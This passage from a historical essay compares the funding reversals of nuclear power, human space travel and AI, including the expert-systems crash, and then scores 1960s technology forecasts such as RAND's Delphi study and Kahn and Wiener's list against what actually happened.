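Other companies followed. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with logic and converse in ordinary language, and other governments then started programmes of their own. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain started the Alvey programme, Europe started ESPRIT, and American companies set up a research consortium. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. The initiative was meant to produce military systems, including a self-driving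 vehicle, and it also funded faster chips and parallel computers.

Some researchers were worried at the height of the boom. In 1984 the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel, which the association published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) described a worst case for the next five years, which he did not think very likely. Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan's project would lead nowhere, every startup would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. McDermott said the scenario was already "called the 'AI Winter' by some", although many histories credit the panel with coining the term.

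Roger Schank, another speaker, explained how it might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and some of their staff had only read a book on the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, he argued, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, who ranked above the people who understood the research. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money than there were scientists to spend it on. Schank also admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within ten years and had not delivered them.

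### The crash and its causes

Most of the scenario came true by the early 1990s. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical machines. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after spending more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million at the time). It had produced working parallel computers but little that customers wanted to buy. Many of the startups closed, and researchers who stayed in the field often called their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

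Hardware makers were among the first to suffer. Many AI programs used the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies founded by MIT researchers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Their market collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well. The Lisp machines did everything their makers had promised, but the forecast about cost was wrong, because the makers of ordinary chips sold far more units and could improve them faster.

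A deeper problem was that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed suddenly at the edge of their subject. A doctor who cannot identify an illness knows that something is odd, but a program with no general knowledge applies whichever rules fit. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, gave the example of a program for skin diseases that would diagnose measles in a rusty car. He tried to solve this with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules, and estimated that the first stage would take 2,000 person-years of work. Cyc now contains 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped.

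Maintenance was the other problem, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. R1's original 480 rules formed about 115,000 pairs. By 1987 the system had more than 6,000 rules, or over 18 million pairs, and DEC had to change about half of the rules every year as its products changed. In 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, and savings of $40 million would easily cover it. Most buyers had no application as valuable. DuPont saved an estimated $10 million a year from 100 systems, an average of $100,000 each, which would pay for roughly one specialist. Companies that had bought the programs to save on scarce experts had to hire specialists to maintain them, at wages that the boom had pushed up.

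Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in research laboratories, both won their inventors the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and startups sold both to large companies in the 1980s. The database companies prospered, and Oracle is now among the world's most successful businesses. Both industries had reckless investors and inflated promises, so these cannot fully explain the crash in expert systems. Ordinary company staff could learn to run a database, but few companies could keep an expert system up to date.

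The evidence for a winter is stronger here than for the 1970s, and Haigh himself calls this one real. In English-language books, mentions of expert systems fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 mentions of artificial intelligence were below a third of their peak. These counts measure attention, not money, and Haigh notes that AI funding in South Korea kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s. But given DARPA's change of direction and the failure of so many companies, American spending on expert systems probably fell by more than half within a decade. Teaching and research held up better, and by 1991 the model curriculum for American computer science students included AI as one of ten main subjects.

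Expectations were also different this time. Muehlhauser concludes that the hopes of the 1980s were mainly for profitable programs in narrow subjects. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three came from extrapolating computer power to an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. In 1982 *Fortune* asked whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of the article was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Lenat's plans for Cyc and some of the publicity for the Fifth Generation were more ambitious, but the companies that bought expert systems were paying for faster orders and cheaper diagnoses. Few of the people who lost money in the crash of the late 1980s had forecast human-level AI, so the crash is weak evidence about such forecasts.

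### Missed dates for capability

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were mainly about capability, and machines did not meet them on time. A computer became chess champion thirty years later than Simon predicted. In 1980, machines still could not do all the work a person can do, at any cost. The explosion of machine-led science that Good predicted did not happen in 1978, and contrary to Minsky's prediction, most areas of intellect were still beyond machines in the late 1990s. In the 1980s, forecasts also failed on cost and deployment, as well as on some narrower capabilities, such as DARPA's self-driving vehicle.

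Lack of money does not explain the earliest of these missed forecasts. Simon's ten-year forecast expired in 1967, when ARPA was funding the main laboratories generously and five years before the Lighthill report. The cuts of the 1970s may have delayed later work, but the programs had already run into the combinatorial explosion. Forecasters in 1957 also could have known how difficult chess was, because Shannon had estimated in 1950 that there were about 10^120 possible games, far too many for any computer to search.

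The optimists were wrong about dates and methods, but less clearly wrong about what was possible. Computers eventually beat the world chess champion, read handwriting and translated scientific papers well enough to be useful. They won at chess by searching through possible moves on much faster machines. The best systems for handwriting and translation are networks that learn from large numbers of examples and in which many components share each function, as Shannon suggested in 1961.

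## How the three reversals compare in timing and cause

Nuclear power, human space travel and AI all lost orders or funding between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, but at different stages of development and different speeds. AI has two columns in the table below because the general research of the 1960s and the expert systems of the 1980s had different customers. The dates are for the United States, and the last three rows are intervals in years.

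| | Nuclear power | Human space travel | Early AI research | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1957 | 1961 | 1956 | Late 1960s |
| Peak of expectations | 1971–72 | 1969 | Between 1956 and 1973 | About 1984 |
| Peak of money or orders | 1973 | 1966 | No series | About 1988 |
| Down by half | 1975 | 1971 | Disputed | Probably early 1990s |
| Low point | 1979 | 1975 | Disputed (1974–80) | About 2010 |
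| Start of recovery | 2008 | 1988 | About 1980 | About 2012 |
| Demonstration to peak | 16 | 5 | – | About 20 |
| Peak to half | 2 | 5 | – | About 5 |
| Peak to recovery | 35 | 22 | – | About 24 |

The nuclear dates are the firmest. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 42 reactor orders in 1973, 28 in 1974, 4 in 1975 and none from 1979 to 2003. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) counts 38 orders in 1972 and 37 in 1973, which would move the peak back a year but leave the collapse in 1975. The first commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started in 1957, although an experimental reactor in Idaho had lit four light bulbs in 1951. The recovery date is generous, because it marks Georgia Power's contract for two reactors at Vogtle, the only ones from that generation of American orders that have produced electricity.

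Reactor orders had also fallen earlier, from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969, before more than quadrupling by 1973. Forecasts of nuclear capacity did not fall during that slump, so it was not a reversal of expectations, but nobody could have known that in 1969 from order counts alone. Even in January 1978, Montgomery and Quirk left open whether the newer slump was also temporary, because orders for large equipment usually come in waves.

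The date of NASA's peak depends on the budget measure. Spending peaked in fiscal 1966, but budget authority, the amount that Congress allows an agency to commit, peaked a year earlier at $5.25 billion, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Spending fell by half only when adjusted for inflation. It then hardly rose until 1988, when the government was paying for a replacement for *Challenger*. No American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981, so a count of crewed flights would date the start of the recovery to 1981 instead of 1988.

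The evidence for the AI dates is much weaker. The 1956 demonstration is the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw that proved theorems in logic. No yearly series of total AI funding exists for the 1960s and 1970s, and Thomas Haigh's membership figures are evidence against a general fall. The first demonstration of expert systems is Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum's group built with the biologist Joshua Lederberg to work out the structure of chemical compounds. The low point of about 2010 is based on Haigh's report in Communications of the ACM that mentions of AI in English-language books were still falling that year, but funding may have started to recover earlier.

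AI also recovered through a different technology, neural networks, which most researchers had abandoned, whereas American utilities eventually ordered reactors that worked on the same principle as the old ones. Haigh notes that a leading AI textbook of 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Someone who correctly predicted in 1990 that AI would recover would still have lost their money if they had bought shares in expert-system companies.

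Reactor orders halved in two years, while NASA's spending took five, partly because a utility can stop ordering at once but an agency has staff to pay and contracts to finish. Spending on reactors continued long after the orders stopped, and the number of operable American units rose from 57 at the end of 1975 to 112 in 1990. The nuclear reversal would have come years later and looked more gradual if measured by construction spending.

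### Famous events and actual turning points

The best-known event in each field is a poor guide to what caused that field's reversal. NASA's budget authority fell by 24% between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1969, before the first Moon landing in July 1969. The landing therefore could not have caused those cuts, though confidence that it would succeed may have made them easier.

In nuclear power, the reversal came before the famous accident at Three Mile Island. American reactor orders had almost stopped four years before it, and by Montgomery and Quirk's count, cancellations exceeded new orders by nine in 1975 and 1976 combined. They described a "rags-to-riches-to-rags" industry 14 months before the accident. The American reactor fleet still grew by more than 60% in the eleven years after the accident, because utilities finished plants they had already started. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue,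 against this evidence, that the accident halted the fleet's growth.

The accident is a more plausible cause of some of the later cancellations. Utilities cancelled 37 reactors from 1975 to 1978 and 48 in the next four years, according to the Energy Information Administration. The accident may explain part of that increase, along with interest rates that reached 20% in 1980. The accident may also have prevented a third wave of orders. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider".

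The Lighthill report has a similar place in the history of British AI, and it partly resulted from doubts the funders already had. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's private papers to show that the Science Research Council steered him before he began. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. The report mattered because it gave the council a respected scientist's reasons for cutting funding, but the council might have made the cuts without it.

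Events like these are memorable because they have a date, a place and often photographs. A change in the growth of electricity demand appears only in annual statistics, and historians may need decades to find the letters behind a funding decision.

### What would have prevented each reversal

A fairer way to compare the causes is to change one factor at a time and ask whether each reversal would still have happened if the technology had worked as promised, cost what its promoters said it would, or kept its political support.

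American reactors did produce electricity, though at first less than planned. The average unit delivered 48% of its theoretical maximum in 1974, while planners had often assumed about 80%. Better performance would have made reactors more attractive, but it would not have created a need for more power stations. And utilities had ordered a record number of reactors in 1973, even though the average that year was only 54%.

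Lower costs would have helped more. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors since 1972. The utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the reactors, trouble raising money for 44, regulation for 37 and a lost cost advantage for 18, often giving several reasons for one plant. Utilities had an interest in blaming regulators and lenders instead of their own planning, so the study checked their reasons against data for the whole industry. It found that regulatory changes could justify a cancellation only by raising costs or causing delays. It also found that many of the cancelled plants would have been worth finishing because they would have replaced expensive oil and gas.

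That last finding suggests that money was as serious a problem as surplus capacity, and cheaper reactors would have needed less money. But utilities were also cancelling coal-fired plants. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covered all types of power plant, put slower growth in demand first among five reasons. Slower growth had made most of the planned expansion unnecessary. If reactors had cost what their makers promised, orders would probably still have halved, but they might not have stayed at zero for decades.

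Political support is harder to judge, because it could mean goodwill or money. Goodwill did little in the United States, where GAO reported in 1989 that the federal government's steps to help the nuclear industry had generally been ineffective. A government that paid for the reactors itself could have kept the programme going, as France did.

Opponents also raised costs by objecting at licensing hearings, and Montgomery and Quirk concluded that the resulting changes in licensing were the main reason costs rose after 1970. But their figures show that permits also took longer when nobody objected. Uncontested applications for a construction permit took an average of 8.7 months if filed in 1966 and 28.3 months if filed in 1970. The 1970 average is rough because it covers only three applications, but it suggests that permits would have been delayed even without opponents.

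Neither a technical failure nor a large cost overrun caused support for space travel to end. The technology worked, and Apollo's final cost of about $25 billion was fairly close to NASA's 1961 estimate of about $20 billion, but the budget fell anyway. The Shuttle missed its cost forecast too late to explain cuts that began in the 1960s, though a cheap Shuttle could have brought more people into orbit in the 1980s. Steady political support would have prevented the reversal, but this is almost true by definition when the government is the only customer.

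Early AI is the opposite case. If programs had been able to do any work a person can do by the mid-1980s, as Simon predicted, the Pentagon and many companies would have wanted them at almost any price. Even with cheaper computers, the methods of the 1960s would still have run into the combinatorial explosion. More government funding would have spared MIT, Stanford and Edinburgh some difficult years, but the forecasts would still have failed.

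For expert systems, capability and cost are hard to separate. The programs did narrow tasks well, but specialists had to write new rules whenever the business changed. A program that could learn from its mistakes would have been both more capable and cheaper to own. Politics played a smaller part. Haigh mentions Reagan-era budget cuts among the reasons DARPA scaled back its programme, but private buyers had other problems.

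These answers are judgements, and the conditions affected each other, since political opposition made reactors more expensive and high costs created political opposition. Even so, the three reversals had different main causes. Nuclear power lost its customers mainly because of demand and cost, and human space travel lost its budget because its buyer had achieved what it wanted. Early AI was the only case where the main problem was that the technology could not do what its makers had predicted.

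### A common habit of overpromising

The opposing view is that all these disappointments came from the same assumption. The blogger Mark Palko argued in *We put a man on the moon. How hard can this be?* (2018) that science and technology advanced so quickly between about 1945 and 1970 that people assumed the pace would continue or increase. Researchers therefore underestimated hard problems and often promised to solve them within a decade. His examples are AI, fusion, the war on cancer and the artificial heart. An American programme begun in 1964 was supposed to put an artificial heart into a patient by the end of the decade.

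The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, extended this to fields outside technology, such as game theory, psychotherapy and Keynesian economics. He suggested that a period of success in each field made people think they were at the beginning or middle of a long climb when they were near the end of it.

All three histories contain good evidence of optimistic forecasts by people who wanted funding. Reactor makers sold plants below cost, expecting later savings. NASA supplied the flight forecasts that justified the Shuttle, and Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The forecasters' interest in funding also explains why intelligent people made similar mistakes at about the same time.

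But fission and the Moon landing fit Palko's theory better as causes of overconfidence than as examples of it. He attributes the optimism about fusion to the short gap of about a decade between the atomic bomb and a reactor reliable enough for a submarine. He uses the Moon landing in the same way in the title of his post. Gelman doubts that journeys to Mars belong on the list, because many people were sceptical about them at the time.

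A second difficulty is that promoters also overpromised in fields that did well. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that forecasts for other areas of computing in the same period, including graphics, databases and communication between people by computer, were also overoptimistic, but later systems met and surpassed them. Because overpromising was common to successes and failures, it cannot explain why one field failed and another did not. Palko and Gelman were also looking for disappointments, so we cannot tell from their lists how often such confidence was justified. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that farm output had grown much faster than the pessimists of 1970 expected.

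Overpromising helps explain how far each field fell. Getting 100 GW of reactors disappoints people who expected 1,000 GW but would have pleased people who expected 80. But overpromising doesn't explain why buyers stopped when they did, which depended more on the conditions of the period.

### Shared conditions from 1966 to 1979

The Vietnam War put pressure on all three fields in different ways. In 1968 Congress passed a 10% surcharge on income tax and required billions of dollars in spending cuts, and NASA was easy to cut because Apollo's costs had already peaked. The war affected AI mainly through universities. Protesters objected to military research at MIT, where Marvin Minsky's group had to work behind locked doors and barricades, and Congress restricted what the Pentagon could fund. The war affected reactors indirectly, because war spending added to inflation, which raised interest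 rates. Montgomery and Quirk show the yield on the safest corporate bonds rising from 5.5% in 1967 to 8.0% in 1970.

Funders also began to ask what research was for. Research paid for by the American defence budget now needed a direct military purpose, and Nixon made the space programme compete with other national priorities. Britain's research council raised similar questions about AI, even though Britain did not fight in Vietnam. Agar traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had also judged another of the period's most ambitious technologies in 1966, when he co-wrote a minority report on the British fusion laboratory at Culham. This pressure had little effect on American utilities, because they were buying power stations rather than funding research.

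The oil shock that began in October 1973 matters most for nuclear power, which it both helped and hurt. Expensive oil made reactors more competitive and persuaded France to build more of them. In the United States it also contributed to a recession and to slower growth in electricity use. By Montgomery and Quirk's figures, construction prices rose by 18% in 1974 and the open-market price of coal quadrupled. The shock cannot explain the earlier turning points in space travel and AI, because NASA's spending had already halved and the government had largely given up on machine translation before it began.

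Trust in large technical projects was declining too, along with trust in the government that paid for many of them. In 1964 about three quarters of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and by 1974 only about a third did. Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. That year a federal court also ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it. By October 1972 the ruling had delayed construction at 48 plants, according to a trade estimate that Montgomery and Quirk cite. There is less evidence that public distrust reduced AI funding, since few people knew how much the government was spending on it.

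All three fields had also grown because of military support. Most American power reactors descend from submarine designs, the first astronauts flew on converted missiles, and military agencies paid for most early AI. According to Haigh, these agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development funding in the 1950s. Some historians therefore explain early AI through the Cold War. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an attempt to protect the United States behind a shield of advanced technology. If the Cold War caused the three fields to expand, a change in Cold War priorities could also have caused them to contract.

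Haigh gives more weight to AI's own weaknesses. The field depended on a few laboratories and expensive computers, and for decades it produced little that companies wanted to buy. He points out that the military also paid for most other computing in the 1940s and 1950s. IBM earned more in the 1950s from special military systems than from its new standard computers, yet the computer industry had no comparable reversal in the 1970s. Chip makers went through the same war, inflation and oil shock but kept growing, because by then they had customers besides the military.

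The comparison with computing suggests that the conditions of the period weakened fields that were already vulnerable but could not cause a reversal by themselves. Those conditions also came too early to explain the crash in expert systems, which began in 1987. The crash is therefore a more independent case than the others, although some of the same people and laboratories were involved in both periods of AI.

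### How many independent cases there are

If war and inflation helped cut funding in several fields at once, each further reversal adds less evidence that large technological promises fail for reasons of their own. Similarly, three polls that call the same list of phone numbers provide less information than three polls with separate lists, because a fault in the shared list affects all three.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose that each case is a noisy measurement of the same thing, such as how badly promising technologies tend to disappoint their funders, and that every measurement has variance σ². The average of n independent measurements has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

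σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of cases is the number of independent measurements whose average would be equally precise:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0, the three cases count as three independent cases. With r = 1, they count as one, because the second and third only repeat the first. With r = 0.5, they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5.

The value of 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured r for these fields and three cases are far too few to estimate it. An r of 0.2 gives 2.1 effective cases, and 0.8 gives about 1.2. The growth of the computer industry is a reason for a lower value, and the fields' common military origins are a reason for a higher one. The correlation may also differ between pairs. If space travel and early AI had a correlation of 0.6, because both depended on the federal budget during the war, and each had a correlation of 0.3 with nuclear power,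 the average would be 0.4 and the effective number of cases about 1.7.

Adding more examples from the same period adds little evidence. With r = 0.5, ten cases count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of cases can count as more than two, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. A critic therefore gains little by adding supersonic airliners, fusion and artificial hearts to the list if the same conditions affected them all. A case from another century or economy would add more evidence.

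The formula corrects for dependence between cases but does not account for whether they are relevant. It applies best to the loss of orders and funding, which the war and inflation could affect in several fields at once. The war and inflation did not make chess or translation harder, so they do not explain the missed dates in early AI. Whatever the value of r, the three reversals include only one clear failure of a field's central forecast about capability.

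## How forecasts fared when nobody picked out the failures

People remember nuclear power, space travel and early AI partly because they disappointed, so these cases cannot show how often forecasts fail. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts and half come true. If historians later write about 30 of the failures and three of the successes, anyone who counts only those 33 will conclude that 91% of forecasts fail. A fairer test takes a list of forecasts written before the outcomes were known and scores as many of them as possible. Two lists from the 1960s cover the same decades as the three reversals and many of the same technologies.

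### The Delphi study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts what would happen over the next 50 years. They worked with RAND, a research organisation that mainly served the US Air Force, and used its Delphi method, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and shows each of them a summary of the previous round's answers. Anonymity was meant to stop a senior or persuasive person from swaying the rest. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 RAND employees and seven RAND consultants. The experts formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart and completed an average of 14 or 15 forms per round.

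Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel which inventions the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years, and merged the answers into 49 items. In the second round, each expert divided 100% probability among several future periods for each item, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance of happening. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the third round, experts who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and in the fourth the panel saw those reasons and could change its dates.

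The science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. "Understand" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly accompanied by diagrams.

The table compares ten of the forecasts with what happened, counting the years from 1964. A date marked "by" comes from Gordon and Helmer's summaries of the world in 1984 and 2000, so the panel's median may have been earlier.

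| Forecast | Expected date | Expected wait (years) | Actual date | Actual wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 4 | 1969 | 5 |
| Organ transplants in common use | By 1984 | 20 | About 1984 | About 20 |
| Automatic language translation | By 1984 | 20 | About 2016 | About 52 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | 20 | Not yet | 62 so far |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 22 | Not yet | 62 so far |
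| Machine with an IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 26 | 2023 | 59 |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 26 | Not yet | 62 so far |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 36 | 2000 | 36 |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | 36 | Not yet | 62 so far |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | 36 | About 1988 | 24 |

Several of the actual dates are judgement calls. Google Translate became much more fluent when it switched to neural networks in 2016, but crude translation programs had existed for decades. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its score at 155. Someone who also required the parts with diagrams would choose a later date. The date for hereditary defects is when doctors in the French gene therapy trial first reported success.

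Three of the ten events happened within 30% of the expected wait, and the world's population grew faster than the panel expected. The two forecasts about machine intelligence came true after more than twice the expected wait. The other four events have not happened. Nobody paid for a Moon base or a Mars expedition. Fusion and weather control remained too difficult, so early AI was not the only field where capability forecasts missed.

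Gordon and Helmer also asked experts for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for an even chance. If that ratio applied to each of the nine technology forecasts in the table, five of the events missed their 90% date: translation, the Moon base, fusion, the IQ score and weather control. If the panel's 90% forecasts had come true nine times in ten, there would have been about one miss. The Mars landing is not counted as a miss, because its 90% date would be about 2029.

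These ten forecasts are not a random sample, since each has a published date and a fairly clear outcome. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a 20-year forecast could miss by up to six years. By this rule, 10 or 11 of the 61 succeeded, about one in six (two of her tables differ by one). That was among the lowest success rates of the 16 documents she examined.

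Vague wording makes any such score uncertain. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood one forecast, for a lightweight rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, because armies had used such weapons since the bazooka of 1942. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an article for RAND, rates the study more highly and counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among its successes. But oral contraception was already on sale in the United States in 1960, and good automatic translation came decades late. Scoring dated forecasts only on whether something ever happened overstates their accuracy.

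### Why agreement is not accuracy

The experts agreed more as the rounds went on. For the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original size, but closer agreement does not show that the forecasts were improving.

Suppose that five experts expect fusion power in 1975, 1980, 1986, 1995 and 2010. They see the median, 1986, and each moves three eighths of the way towards it. Their dates are now about 1979, 1982, 1986, 1992 and 2001. The spread has shrunk to five eighths of what it was, but the median has not moved. Fusion power had not arrived by 2026, so the most cautious expert's new date is less accurate than the old one. Discussion helps only if the people who change their dates have learned something, and it cannot remove an error that all the experts share, such as the belief that a difficult problem is nearly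 solved.

Some dates in the study moved a long way in a few months. The science panel's median for wide use of drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had partly changed, so the apparent consensus on 1983 is a poor guide to the evidence. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that feedback puts mild social pressure on people, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views.

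Ten years later RAND published a much harsher judgement, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and related publications against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman objected that organisers chose "experts" without a consistent definition, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complicated issues. Experts and lay people often gave indistinguishable answers. He described the agreement that Delphi produced as group suggestion instead of real consensus, and recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had validated it.

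Sackman's criticism of the procedure was sound, but he did not measure how accurate the forecasts were, and in 1974 most of the forecast dates had not yet arrived. He acknowledged that he had not proved the results of most Delphi studies unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi with other ways of forecasting. A committee that meets in person can also have vague questions and shared errors, and a chairman can dominate it.

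### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each one was highly likely, and that they themselves would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

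Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate every forecast on the list. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 a prediction that might still come true, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation, for hours or for months, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap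 ground-based missile defence.

The result does not depend much on who did the scoring. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, rescored the list because the original score seemed low to him. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close.

Whether 45% is a bad score depends on what Kahn and Wiener claimed. They also wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, and agreeing that something is likely is weaker than saying it will happen. Muehlhauser infers how confident they were from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each of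 its 100 innovations had a probability above 83%. On that reading, at least 83 should have happened, and Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident.

That is the most natural reading, though perhaps too literal for a loosely written book. Bad luck does not plausibly explain the shortfall. If the outcomes had been independent, each with an 83% probability, the standard deviation of the number of successes would have been about four. The actual number was almost ten standard deviations below the expected number. The outcomes were not independent, since a war or a recession can delay many technologies together, but computing and satellites did well in the same years that other fields fell short.

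It is harder to say whether Kahn and Wiener had any skill. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline. A list of safe, uninformative predictions could score 90%.

The differences between fields are more informative than the total. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, health, materials, and transport. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. If, for example, 20 of the 100 forecasts were about computers and communication, only about 36% of the other 80 would have been correct.

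Albright suspected that steady trends explained the difference. Computer components had been getting cheaper and more capable for years. Each improvement made new uses affordable, and cheaper computers also lowered the cost of further research. He advised forecasters to look for such trends.

Other forecasts about computers did not share this success, including Simon's and Good's predictions of machines that could do all human work and the 1964 automation panel's forecast about an IQ test. Putting computers in offices required cheaper and smaller versions of existing machines, but the AI forecasts could come true only with methods that nobody had invented.

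### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also underestimated technologies, sometimes greatly. In the early 1980s the American telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many people would have mobile phones in 2000, and McKinsey reportedly answered 900,000. In 2000 the United States had about 109 million subscribers, and the world had more than 700 million. Retellings disagree about whether the forecast covered the United States or the whole world, so it was too low by a factor of about 120 or about 800.

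Solar power is a better-documented case. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) compiled 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large computer models of the energy system and the economy that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with 23% for the average projection and 46% for the most optimistic.

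The population panel of 1964 made a similar mistake. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Its median for 2100 was around eight billion, which the world reached in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's curve lay well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year from the panel's starting population of about 3.1 billion would have produced 6.4 billion people by 2000. That figure is 5% too high, while the panel's forecast was 16% too low.

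Forecasters can also underestimate progress by leaving developments off their list. None of the automation panel's 25 final items describes a personal computer, although the list includes household robots and newspapers printed at home. Gordon and Helmer warned that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A score such as Mullins's doesn't count omissions because it covers only what the forecasters thought of.

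Writers who worry about dangerous technologies often cite forecasts that were too pessimistic about technical progress. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said 10%. Three years later he started the first reactor. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such cases to argue that even leading experts may fail to foresee a technology.

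Famous cases of pessimism are as selective as famous cases of optimism. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, observes that events with a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten, so Fermi's 10% estimate may have been a good one. To find out, we would need a larger set of his predictions, not chosen for their failures. A commenter answered that Rutherford's case still supports Ord and Yudkowsky, because his dismissal provoked the physicist Leo Szilard into thinking of the chain reaction, and Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect. A single case can show that experts are sometimes badly surprised, but not how often this happens.

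Mullins and her colleagues took a larger sample of 769 forecasts, each looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents on technology, the economy, population, energy and the environment. They could establish the outcome of 435, and 152 of these (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule. Mullins found that events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it.

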